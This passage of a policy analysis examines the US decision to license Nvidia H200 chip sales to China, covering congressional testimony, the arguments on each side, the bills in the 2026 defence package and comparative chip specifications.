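Neither mismatch proves the report wrong. BIS continued to approve sales after May, and Kessler reportedly pressed his staff to approve them faster. Nvidia could also have moved chips to Hong Kong while still owning them, which would make them shipped but not sold. But the company told the Washington Examiner that it had made only "limited shipments" under the H200 programme, which fits poorly with a figure of more than 600,000 chips. The Hong Kong figure rests on two anonymous sources, so it deserves less confidence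 than the licence tables or Nvidia's accounts.

### Whether Lutnick's statement was accurate

Lutnick was right that no H200s had been sold to China by 22 April. His department's records, Reuters' reporting and Nvidia's accounts all support this, and none of the later figures casts doubt on it. When Coons asked him to confirm that no chips had gone to companies that might pass them to the military, Lutnick answered "that's my understanding", but he could have been more confident.

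Lutnick said that the Chinese "have not bought any", but Nvidia had said that it had orders, and a customer who has placed an order has arguably bought something, even if nothing has arrived. His claim that Beijing had not let companies buy the chips is harder to defend than his claim that none had been sold, because Beijing had reportedly given some companies conditional approval in January.

The more serious problem is that Lutnick did not tell Coons how many H200s the department had licensed, though Coons had asked. The answer by then was probably a six-figure number, and Lutnick did not offer to send it later. According to Coons's letter, Lutnick did acknowledge at the hearing that the department had licensed H200 exports. This is not in the transcript, but even if Coons knew that licences existed, he did not know how many chips they covered.

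The number of chips licensed affected how much Lutnick's statement that none had been sold could reassure senators. If the department had licensed only a few, most of the trade would still have needed its approval, and Congress might have tried to influence those decisions. If it had already licensed hundreds of thousands, much of the trade would have depended instead on Nvidia, its customers and the Chinese government. Tens of thousands of chips had probably gone to China by the end of August.

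## The case for selling the H200 to China

At the Senate hearing, Lutnick said more about the chips the United States was withholding than about why it was willing to sell the H200. The only reason he gave was the "delicate balance" with Xi. Other supporters of the sales argue that the chip is too old to threaten America's lead, that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market, and that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's products will stay tied to American technology. They also cite the revenue from the sales.

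Huang made the longest public case for the sales in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Nvidia stood to earn billions from them, and a critical commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, warns that he was "doubtless talking his agenda and book". His reasoning still deserves an answer because much of it matches what officials have said.

### Old, but good enough to sell

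David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, called the H200 a "lagging" chip four days after Trump announced the sales. According to the Bloomberg report of his remarks (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), the administration justified the decision partly on the grounds that the chip was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest. Officials also believed that Huawei already offered comparable power through its Cloud Matrix 384, a system that links hundreds of weaker processors. Some saw the H200 as a compromise, since Nvidia had earlier pushed to export a version of Blackwell. Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its announcement of the January rule that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

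But the chip cannot be too far behind. If Huawei's chips were just as good, few Chinese companies would choose Nvidia's, and the sales would not take customers from Huawei. *US Approves H200 Chip Sales to Chinese Firms as Senate Advances Bill* (Nair, 2026) quotes Trump describing this balance: "It's not the highest level, but it's a pretty good level."

In December 2025 the H200 was better than Huawei's best chip and worse than America's best, but Huawei expects to match it in late 2027. After that, Washington would have to allow sales of a newer chip to keep winning Chinese customers. The January rule sets fixed ceilings on performance, so BIS would have to change it again. Anyone who accepts this argument for the H200 will therefore probably face the same argument about Blackwell within a couple of years.

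### How Chinese developers would come to depend on Nvidia

In October 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Fortune, 2025). He also said that about half the world's AI researchers are in China and that it was a mistake not to have them build on American technology (Fortune, 2025). His argument depends on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

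A GPU is fast only if a program divides the work among thousands of small processors and keeps them supplied with data. CUDA gives programmers the tools to do this, along with libraries of ready-made routines for common tasks such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia has developed CUDA since 2007 and designed it only for its own chips.

Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They use a general toolkit such as PyTorch, which passes the work to Nvidia's libraries, and they can often move a simple model to another company's chips with few changes. But engineers at a large AI developer write their own routines to gain speed, and they would have to rewrite and tune these for Huawei's chips. They would then have to check the results, because small numerical errors can ruin a training run that lasts for weeks. They would also need to learn how thousands of Huawei chips behave and fail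 in a cluster. Meanwhile, competitors that had stayed with Nvidia could be improving their models.

Each new user also makes CUDA more useful to the others. When one developer publishes a faster routine or finds a bug, other users benefit, which gives newcomers a reason to join.

Huang's concern extends beyond China, because Chinese companies publish many open models that anyone can download. A company in India or the Middle East that adopts one of these models has a reason to buy whichever chips the developer tuned it for, Nvidia's or Huawei's. Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

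Lutnick made this argument more bluntly in 2025, when he spoke of getting China "addicted" to American technology. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H20 raises the questions of how addicted China would let itself become and whether the United States could ever use the addiction as leverage. Washington could threaten to cut off supplies, but each threat would give Chinese developers another reason to stop using American technology. It had already stopped sales of the H20 for several months that year.

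Patel doubted the lock-in was that strong. He pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and that Chinese companies could do the same. He added that China had bought Teslas and iPhones for years and still built successful rivals to both. Huang replied that "a lot of work" goes into moving a model. He said people can change car brands in a day, but computing platforms such as x86 and Arm, the two main families of ordinary processors, are hard to replace.

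When asked for evidence that switching away from CUDA is difficult, Huang said, "I am the evidence", and pointed to Nvidia's success. That is weak evidence, because customers may have chosen Nvidia for its faster chips and not for CUDA. Switching costs also matter least to the largest developers, which can spread them over huge purchases. The companies that wanted the most H200s, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, are therefore among those that could leave CUDA most easily. Universities and small firms would find it harder.

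### What it would take to slow China's chipmakers

Sacks defended sales of the H20 in July 2025 by pointing to Huawei. "You just don't want to hand Huawei the entire Chinese market," he said, according to Wccftech, when Nvidia could win a large part of it with a less capable chip. On this view, every order that goes to Nvidia leaves Huawei with less money to spend on its next design.

For that to work, Chinese companies have to buy H200s instead of Chinese chips. Suppose they want a million AI chips a year, all equally good, and Chinese factories can make only 600,000. Nvidia could then sell them 400,000 without taking any orders from Huawei or its Chinese rivals. If the factories could make the full million, every chip Nvidia sold would replace a Chinese one.

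Critics say China is in the first position. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to Lutnick that American controls had kept two Chinese companies, the foundry SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, from producing key components at scale. It cited a Wall Street Journal report of a shortage so severe that Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also noted that Huawei could not match Nvidia's production volume. Conditions had not improved much by May 2026, when Chen, Lawder and colleagues reported for Reuters that Chinese factories were struggling to raise output and that many Chinese AI services had been rationing access.

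Huang disputes this. He told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, that China had plenty of processors and memory, and that its abundant energy let it make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In May he said that Huawei had had a record year and was "flourishing in our absence" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*). But Huawei also sells phones and telecoms equipment, so a record year does not show that it can make enough AI chips. Chinese companies' orders for two million more chips also suggest that they did not have all they needed. Huang may have meant only that China had enough for its military, since he was speaking partly about national security.

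Patel asked how Huang could claim both that Chinese companies would prefer Nvidia's chips and that they would manage just as well without them. Huang replied, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." The two claims are compatible only if Huawei can supply the chips that Nvidia does not, and the reports of shortages suggest that it could not in 2026.

Supporters have a better answer, which does not depend on Huang's production figures. A company that cannot get an H200 may wait for a Huawei chip, and its order helps Huawei raise money to expand production. Nvidia's sales could therefore hurt Huawei later even if they don't reduce its sales now. But the extra computing power would reach Chinese AI developers at once, while the damage to Huawei would take years to appear.

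Even then, Beijing could make up for Huawei's lost orders. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that it was considering incentives of up to $70 billion for its chip industry. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that H200 sales in China could bring in $10 billion a year, so the package could equal up to seven years of sales. Comparing the package with sales favors Nvidia's side of the argument, because Huawei would lose only the profit on the orders it missed.

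The sales would also have to be large and lasting. Developers have little reason to commit to a platform if they can buy only a few of its chips or if Washington may cut off the supply. Yet officials have defended the sales by stressing how small they are. When Kessler played down the shipments in July, he also told Congress that his bureau had screened buyers and refused some purchases, according to FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that opposes the sales. Small, screened sales may reassure people who worry about China's military, but a few tens of thousands of chips could hardly keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia or take much of Huawei's market.

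### Two readings of Beijing's refusal

Sacks was among the first to doubt that the plan would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said on 12 December 2025, citing a news report. He said Washington had hoped to take market share from Huawei by selling less advanced chips, but the Chinese government had "figured that out".

China may not let itself become dependent on American technology, whatever Washington offers. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called the idea of addicting China to American technology "ridiculous" in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H200. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing cares more about creating customers for Chinese chipmakers than about getting Nvidia's better hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

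The other reading is that Beijing kept the chips out because it expected them to sell well. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer came close to saying this in May, when he said the Chinese sometimes see American technology as a threat because, when the United States is ahead, "they feel that can stop their own growth". Beijing would not have needed to restrict the H200 if it thought Chinese companies would ignore it.

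Both readings are probably right. Chinese companies wanted the chips, and unrestricted sales might well have hurt Huawei. Beijing knew this, so it did not allow unrestricted sales. It could choose which sales to allow, and by the summer it was reportedly letting in small numbers, mainly for training. Such purchases help Chinese AI developers where they most need it and do little harm to Chinese chipmakers, so they are the sales the dependence argument justifies least.

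Supporters can answer the charge that the offer was pointless by saying that the United States loses nothing by making it. "If we lose it, we lose it. But why do we concede it?" Huang asked Patel. If Beijing refuses, China gets no extra computing power, and its own companies are hurt by the refusal. This answer is fair, but it does not address a partial refusal, in which Beijing takes only the chips it wants.

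Huang also blames the earlier controls. Nvidia had nearly the whole market before 2022, even though Beijing had been subsidising Chinese chipmakers for years, so Chinese developers evidently depended on it then. In May 2026 he told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, and eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that he saw this as a direct result of American limits. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) partly agrees, arguing that the controls serve Beijing's goal of self-reliance by pushing companies towards Chinese suppliers. If so, the refusal of 2026 shows how hard it is to restore dependence, but not what would have happened if Washington had never restricted the chips.

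Shortly before the May summit, DeepSeek said it had optimised its latest model for Huawei's chips for the first time, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). This supported the case for selling, because it was close to the outcome Huang had warned about a month earlier. But it also showed that a capable developer can adapt to Huawei's chips when it has enough reason to, which makes CUDA's hold look weaker than he had claimed.

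Other evidence suggests that Chinese developers had not left Nvidia. Technopolis News reported in November that every leading Chinese AI model showed signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. An export lawyer quoted in the report thought the training might have taken place in data centres abroad. If the report is right, the ban had not driven these developers away from CUDA, and Washington did not need H200 sales to keep them on it. The developers would also have had access to better chips than the H200.

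Three days after the summit ended, Huang was still saying, "My sense is that over time the market will open" (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia's CEO Sees China Opening Market to AI Chips From US*, 2026). Beijing let in some chips that summer, but Nvidia had stopped shipping them by mid-November.

### The money

Trump's own reasons were mostly economic. In *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25*, Trump (2025) promised that the policy would "support American Jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American Taxpayers". Huang likewise says that exports bring in revenue, taxes and jobs. Profits from China could also help pay for Nvidia's research on the next generation of chips that American companies use.

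Huang valued the Chinese market for data-centre chips at $50 billion in 2025, though that covers much more than the H200. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated H200 sales to China at $10 billion a year, of which the government's 25% share could have been up to $2.5 billion.

Nvidia's actual licensed sales to China were much smaller, at about $3.3 billion in the two quarters from late April to late October 2026. The duty on those sales would be between $660 million and $825 million, depending on whether Nvidia's prices already included it. The total would be higher if the chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong had also passed through the United States. Either way, the duty would be a tiny share of federal revenue, which exceeds $5 trillion a year.

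Nvidia did not obviously need the money for research either. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, before it had sold any H200s to China, its revenue rose 85% from a year earlier to $81.6 billion. The revenue argument is stronger for the hundreds of thousands of H200s that Nvidia had already built, since it had paid for them and American customers increasingly wanted newer chips. But that is a reason to sell existing stock, and it would not justify a lasting change in export policy.

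Huang pressed Patel to admit that "any marginal sales" benefit the American technology industry. They do, but nobody in this dispute thinks Nvidia would lose money on the chips. Critics claim that the harm to national security outweighs the profit, and the size of the profit matters only in comparison with that harm.

### The bargain with Xi

Lutnick never told the senators what the United States would get from China in return for the H200. The implied argument is that chip sales help keep relations calm and give Trump something to trade. Sacks defended Trump's freedom to make such trades in January, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee was considering a bill to let Congress block chip licences. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reported that he endorsed a post saying the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China. The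 committee advanced the bill by 42 votes to 2.

Washington most wanted a steady supply of rare earths from Beijing, the minerals that American chipmakers and aerospace companies need. In October 2025 the two governments agreed to a truce in which the United States lowered tariffs and China kept exporting the minerals. If the H200 was a useful part of the bargain, the May summit was a good time to use it.

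Greer had already told Congress that the talks would concentrate on "non-sensitive goods", The Star reported in April. L'Orient Today's *Trump takes Nvidia CEO on quest to open up China* reported that Trump nevertheless brought Huang along at the last minute and said his "very first request" to Xi would be to open up China to American business. Afterwards, Greer said in an interview quoted by Hunnicutt (2026) that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting", but Trump said the H200 did come up. They may have been describing different conversations, or distinguishing between American controls and Chinese purchases.

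Chronicle.lu's *Trump leaves Beijing with few wins but warm words for Xi* reports that the summit produced no breakthrough on the H200 and no official resolution of the rare earths problem. The chip decision may have created some goodwill and kept relations from being worse, but no one has identified a Chinese concession made in return.

A concession is useful in a negotiation only if the other side wants it. By May, Trump was asking Xi to open China's market, while Greer was calling the purchase of H200s "a sovereign decision for China" that might help the country in the long run. Sacks had said publicly that the sales were meant to take business from Huawei. Beijing had little reason to offer anything in return for chip sales that American officials had described as a way to weaken Chinese industry.

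## The case against selling the H200 to China

Critics in both parties would have opposed the sales even if Beijing had offered something in return. They argued that the H200 would ease the worst shortage in China's AI industry, and that nobody could limit the benefit to civilians. They also feared that American buyers would run short of chips, and they objected to the government taking a share of the proceeds.

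Members of Congress made most of these points within five weeks of Trump's announcement, in three letters to the Commerce Department. The Senate Banking Committee (2025) published the first, which Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and six other Democratic senators sent Lutnick on 12 December. They asked him twelve questions, starting with how many H200s the administration planned to approve.

### China's shortage of computing power

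David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made the argument about computing power most fully in *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. He granted that China has excellent engineers, enormous energy resources and a government willing to spend, but said it lacks chips, which he called its "principal chokepoint in the AI race". A developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, so selling chips to China gives it the input it finds hardest to get elsewhere.

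According to Feith, leaders at the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their plans. They may have been hoping to get the controls lifted, but companies are reluctant to tell customers and investors that they are short of computing power.

Feith also answered the claim that export controls only push China to build its own industry. He pointed out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without comparable American controls on those products. China's drive for self-reliance is also older than the chip controls. These examples suggest that Beijing would keep supporting Huawei if Washington lifted the controls, though they do not prove that the controls had no effect on Huawei.

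Feith also disagrees with Huang about what the United States should be trying to sell. Huang worries that the world will adopt Chinese models tuned for Huawei's chips, while Feith worries more about how good Chinese models are. Chinese companies that train on Nvidia's chips can then compete with American cloud and AI companies abroad. In his view, if Nvidia gains market share in China, the rest of the American industry could lose more than Nvidia gains.

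Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), thought Beijing was using the H200 as a stopgap. In FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026), he argued that the purchases relieved pressure on leading Chinese companies while they prepared to switch to domestic chips. Beijing could then stop the purchases whenever it liked.

Feith himself described a gap in the argument about computing power. The administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 without replacing it. Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a clarification on 31 May 2026. Feith suggested that access to better chips might help explain why China had not taken any H200s by April. Refusing a company the H200 achieves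 little if it can use a Blackwell abroad, so he also wanted Congress to address smuggling and remote access.

### Civilian buyers and the Chinese military

Hours before Trump's announcement, the Justice Department said it had shut down a network smuggling H100s and H200s to China. It called such chips "integral to modern military applications". All three congressional letters used that phrase against the administration, and Warren's group asked Lutnick whether he agreed with it.

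Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the phrase to make a legal argument. He and Warren wrote to Kessler, the head of BIS, on 22 December, as Briceno (2025) reported in *Democrats warn Trump greenlighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*. The Export Control Reform Act makes it American policy to restrict exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country. Meeks argued that if the chips were integral to military applications, licensing them went against that policy.

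The law gives the administration more discretion than this suggests, because it also says that the government should use export controls only as far as necessary, after considering the effect on the American economy. And prosecutors announcing a smuggling case had an incentive to stress how dangerous the goods were. Still, it was awkward for two departments to describe the same chip so differently, and Lutnick did not try to reconcile the descriptions in April.

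Hawks doubt that screening buyers can prevent military use. An H200 that a cloud company uses for online shopping can later run a military model without modification. China also has a policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian companies share technology with the armed forces, and its laws oblige companies to help the security services. A buyer could therefore answer a licence application honestly and still have to help the military later. Coons had this risk in mind when he asked Lutnick about Alibaba.

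Burnham wrote that each chip "may be used directly by the Chinese military", but he did not identify any delivered H200 that the military had used. Kessler told Congress that buyers had to accept inspections, but Burnham objected that Kessler did not say whether any had happened.

### Competition with American buyers

Warren's group also warned that sales to China could harm American start-ups, universities and national laboratories. Senators of both parties had already tried to prevent this with the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers the right to buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the bill, and *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025), published by his office, lists Warren and Coons among the original cosponsors. The Senate passed it in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final defence law for fiscal 2026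 after Nvidia opposed it.

Banks says the January rule incorporated the bill's core principles, and the rule does require exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. But BIS can drop that condition whenever it chooses, which it could not do if the condition were in a statute.

The objection that selling H200s to China leaves American buyers short of chips looked stronger in December 2025 than it does now. Several hundred thousand H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, and it is hard to argue that they are causing a shortage for American buyers. The objection would matter again if Nvidia made many more H200s for China, because these need memory and factory time that could go into newer chips for American customers.

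### The government's share

A group of House members wrote to Lutnick on 12 January, the day before BIS changed its rule. They said the 25% charge was probably illegal and created "a perverse incentive" to approve more chips than was good for national security (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026). The government now loses revenue if an official refuses a licence for security reasons.

This argument is not a very convincing account of what happened in 2026. The duty was tiny next to federal revenue, and by May BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips requested. The precedent is a bigger worry, because once a president has accepted payment for relaxing one control, exporters can offer to pay for further changes, and Nvidia has more valuable chips to sell than the H200.

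Warren's group also asked how the decision would affect allies. Washington wants the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from selling chipmaking machines to China, which costs those companies a lot of business. That is harder to ask while the United States takes a quarter of the value of its own companies' chip sales to China.

The senators also raised "the appearance of corruption", citing press reports of Huang's lobbying and of an Nvidia-linked donation to Trump's White House ballroom. They did not show that the donation influenced the decision. They complained that the public could not tell whether it had, because the administration had not explained how it made the decision.

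### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025. John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House select committee on China, was an original cosponsor, according to *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement of the bill by FDD Action, the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

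Mast modelled the bill on the way Congress reviews foreign arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* explains that Congress would then have 30 days to block the export by joint resolution. The committee's version also banned sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026).

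Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* overstated Congress's power by describing this as giving it ultimate control over the exports. The president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Trump vetoed three such resolutions on arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, and the Senate failed to override any of them.

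The notices might matter more than the power to block. Coons had to ask Lutnick in public how many H200s the department had licensed, and the House committee did not publish its figures until November. Under the Act, the responsible committees would learn of each licence a month before BIS issued it.

Mast's committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026. Meeks supported it, although he would have preferred to ban H200 sales outright. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted present and warned that the bill would start to turn Congress into a regulator. He wanted any congressional review to come at the start of the application process so that it would not hold up production.

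### The tougher version of June 2026

In June, Mast submitted a much stricter text as an amendment to the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed this bill every year for decades, so members often use it to carry measures that might not get through alone. Under Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the H200 trade would go through these steps:

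1. Every existing licence to send such chips to Chinese companies would end on the day the law took effect.
2. BIS would have to refuse new applications within one business day. This would last until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.
3. BIS could then approve licences again, but only after giving two congressional committees the application, the proposed licence and its supporting analysis at least 30 days in advance. A submission made between 10 July and 7 September would need 60 days.

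The amendment sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that was slow to write one would prolong the ban.

BIS would also have to certify several things about each sale, and some would be very hard to certify. One is that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. BIS could hardly certify that about Alibaba or Tencent while the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies. Another is that the sale will not harm America's lead over China in total installed computing power. Read literally, this could rule out any sale, because every chip sold to China narrows the lead a little.

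The amendment would ban outright any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more, the same as BIS's ceiling. The H200, at about 15,800, falls below it. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limit drops to 4,800, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to fit just under the higher limit. BIS could change these limits only with the approval of an interagency committee, and not until two years after the strategy reached Congress.

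### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The Senate took a milder approach. Banks introduced the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act on 30 April, eight days after Lutnick's hearing. FDD Action (2026) lists Warren as co-lead and Shaheen, who had questioned Lutnick about chip sales, among the cosponsors. In July, Banks got the Act into the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a reprint of his press release.

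That version would ban the most advanced chips for 18 months. For less advanced ones, the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports would not undermine American supply, break the rules on who may use them or help unauthorised users gain remote access. Banks said the Act would write the existing controls in the January H200 rule into law. That would keep the H200 trade legal and make its conditions harder to remove.

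By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's, as Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Leaders of both chambers then agreed to put three chip bills into the combined package. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. It was the first time he had signalled support for the bills, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

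None of the three was law on 4 December. The negotiators had not yet released the package, which both chambers still had to pass and Trump had to sign. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting of an 18-month Blackwell ban and a 30-day period for Congress to block other licences. Neither the article nor Banks's summary mentions ending existing licences, which Mast had proposed in June.

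| Bill | Main effect | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans Blackwell-class sales to China for 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to review other licences | Agreed for the defence package, not law |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Agreed for the defence package, not law |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines in China | Agreed for the defence package, not law |
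| GAIN AI Act | Gives American customers first refusal on advanced chips | Passed the Senate in 2025, left out of that year's final defence law |
| Meeks's bill of December 2025 | Bans sales of the H200 and better chips to China | Awaiting a committee vote in January 2026, not among the three bills in the package |

The Banking Committee also wants to question Lutnick again. It has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

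### How the White House and Nvidia replied

Sacks complained that the bill would tie Trump's hands. Mast replied that it supported Trump's own policy of withholding the best chips. According to Roll Call, Mast wrote that Sacks was free to recommend that Trump allow H200 sales, but that Mast recommended against them.

Both men had a point about Blackwell. The bill matched Trump's policy, but putting the ban in law would stop Trump from trading it away. Sacks wanted to keep that option, and the bill's supporters wanted to remove it. The administration was not wholly hostile to the bill, however. Roll Call reported that Mast told his committee he had based part of the text on the administration's technical advice.

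Nvidia's position has shifted, at least in public. In 2025 it lobbied against the GAIN AI Act with White House backing. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 both companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip measures in the defence bill. When Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, appeared before the Banking Committee on 3 December, Banks complained that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and asked him, "And now you're saying you're for it?"

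That week Nvidia had also announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software for tracking processors, a step towards what the Chip Security Act would require. Nvidia also has less to lose by supporting the bills than it did a year earlier, since it no longer expects any revenue from China.

Beijing also objected to the three measures, denouncing them in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

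### Whether to ban, cap or supervise the sales

The hawks agree on Blackwell but not on the H200. Meeks wanted a ban, and Coons told Lutnick he hoped the department would not license any sales. Mast advised Trump against the sales but wrote a bill that allowed them under supervision. When Representative Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a statement that selling H200s to China endangers national security, the committee rejected it along party lines. Mast said adding the statement would disregard the security conditions in the bill. Many Republicans were evidently unwilling to condemn Trump's policy even though they were willing to restrain it.

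A cap makes sense if the danger depends mainly on how many chips China gets. The Institute for Progress had warned mainly against large sales, and BIS later limited the largest buyers to 75,000 Nvidia chips each. But a limit on each buyer does not limit the total, because more buyers can apply. Burnham opposed even small sales, arguing that Beijing can direct a few chips to the companies that need them most.

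A law requiring supervision is easier to pass, but its effect depends on who carries it out. Under Mast's June text, the certifications would be signed by Kessler, who reportedly pressed his staff to approve H200 exports faster. Congress could object, but it would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

Feith told senators that chipmaking machines might matter more than any other export, including the H200, because they would let China make its own chips instead of only adding to its computing power today. Burnham also urged Congress to tighten controls on those machines. On this view, banning the H200 but not the machines would protect America's lead only until Chinese factories caught up.

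Warren backs all three measures in the defence package and summed up the first as "Don't send chips to China". According to Banks and Faisal, the AI OVERWATCH Act would still let the Commerce Department license H200s for China.

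## How much computing power the sales would have added

How much the United States gave up by licensing the H200 depends on how many chips China received and how much computing power it could produce itself. In December 2025 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that what really mattered was whether China bought a few hundred thousand chips of this class or several million. Nvidia's revenue suggests that Chinese customers had bought about 122,000 by late October 2026. Their combined processing speed is about a seventh of the estimated total for all the chips Huawei would make that year. If every Nvidia and AMD chip that BIS had approved by May had arrived, their combined speed would have been slightly more than that Huawei total.

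### The H200 and its alternatives

The table compares the H200 with Nvidia's weakened H20, three Huawei chips and the B200 from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The speeds of the H20 and the Ascend 910C come from IFP, and the Ascend 950 figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centres.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
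|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | about 2,400 | 96 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 1,000 | about 8,000 | 128 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 1,000 | about 8,000 | 144 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | about 12,000 | 128 | 3,200 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 | 4,800 |
| B200 | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | 180 | 8,000 |

The common claim that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20 goes back at least to IFP's study of 7 December 2025, the day before Trump's announcement. IFP wrote "almost 6x", but the speeds it listed for the two chips give a ratio of 6.7. It may have meant that the H200 was almost six times *more* powerful, since the difference between the two is 5.7 times the H20's speed. Later that month, McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, gave the figure as "over six times", which is closer to the calculated ratio.

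The claim is only about calculating speed. Some work depends more on memory, and the H200 reads its memory just 20% faster than the H20 and has 47% more of it.

A chip runs a model in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the user's whole request at once. It fetches each number from memory once and uses it many times, so its speed depends mainly on how fast it can calculate. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer piece by piece and rereads the model from memory for each piece, so its speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth. The H20 is nearly as good as the H200 at decode but far behind it at prefill and training.

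Memory size determines how many users a chip can serve at once. The chip stores intermediate results for every open conversation in a key-value cache so that it does not have to process the earlier text again. A model that takes up 70 gigabytes leaves 10 gigabytes for conversations on an H100, which has 80, and 71 on an H200, which has 141. IFP says this is why the H200 runs Llama 2 almost twice as fast as the H100.

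Training a model takes even more memory, because the chips also have to hold the pending change to each of the model's numbers and the running averages that most training methods use to set the size of that change. With less memory per chip, a developer has to split the model across more chips, which then spend more time exchanging data.

A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough for a model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each. Eight H20s have 768 gigabytes, which is too little for the same model. An essay on longform.social suggests that memory limits like these, as well as doubts about the value of larger models, explain why Chinese start-ups have kept their models at or below roughly a trillion parameters. The arithmetic is sound, but the explanation of the start-ups' motives is a guess.

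Blackwell's advantage over the H200 at running models is about 1.7-fold per dollar, going by IFP's breakdown of the thirtyfold figure Nvidia has advertised. Nvidia had Blackwell calculate with 4-bit numbers and the H200 with 8-bit ones, which accounts for a factor of 2. It also linked 72 Blackwell chips with its fastest connections but only eight H200s, which accounts for a factor of 3.5. Blackwell costs more, and adjusting for price removes a further factor of 2.5. Dividing 30 by these three factors gives about 1.7.

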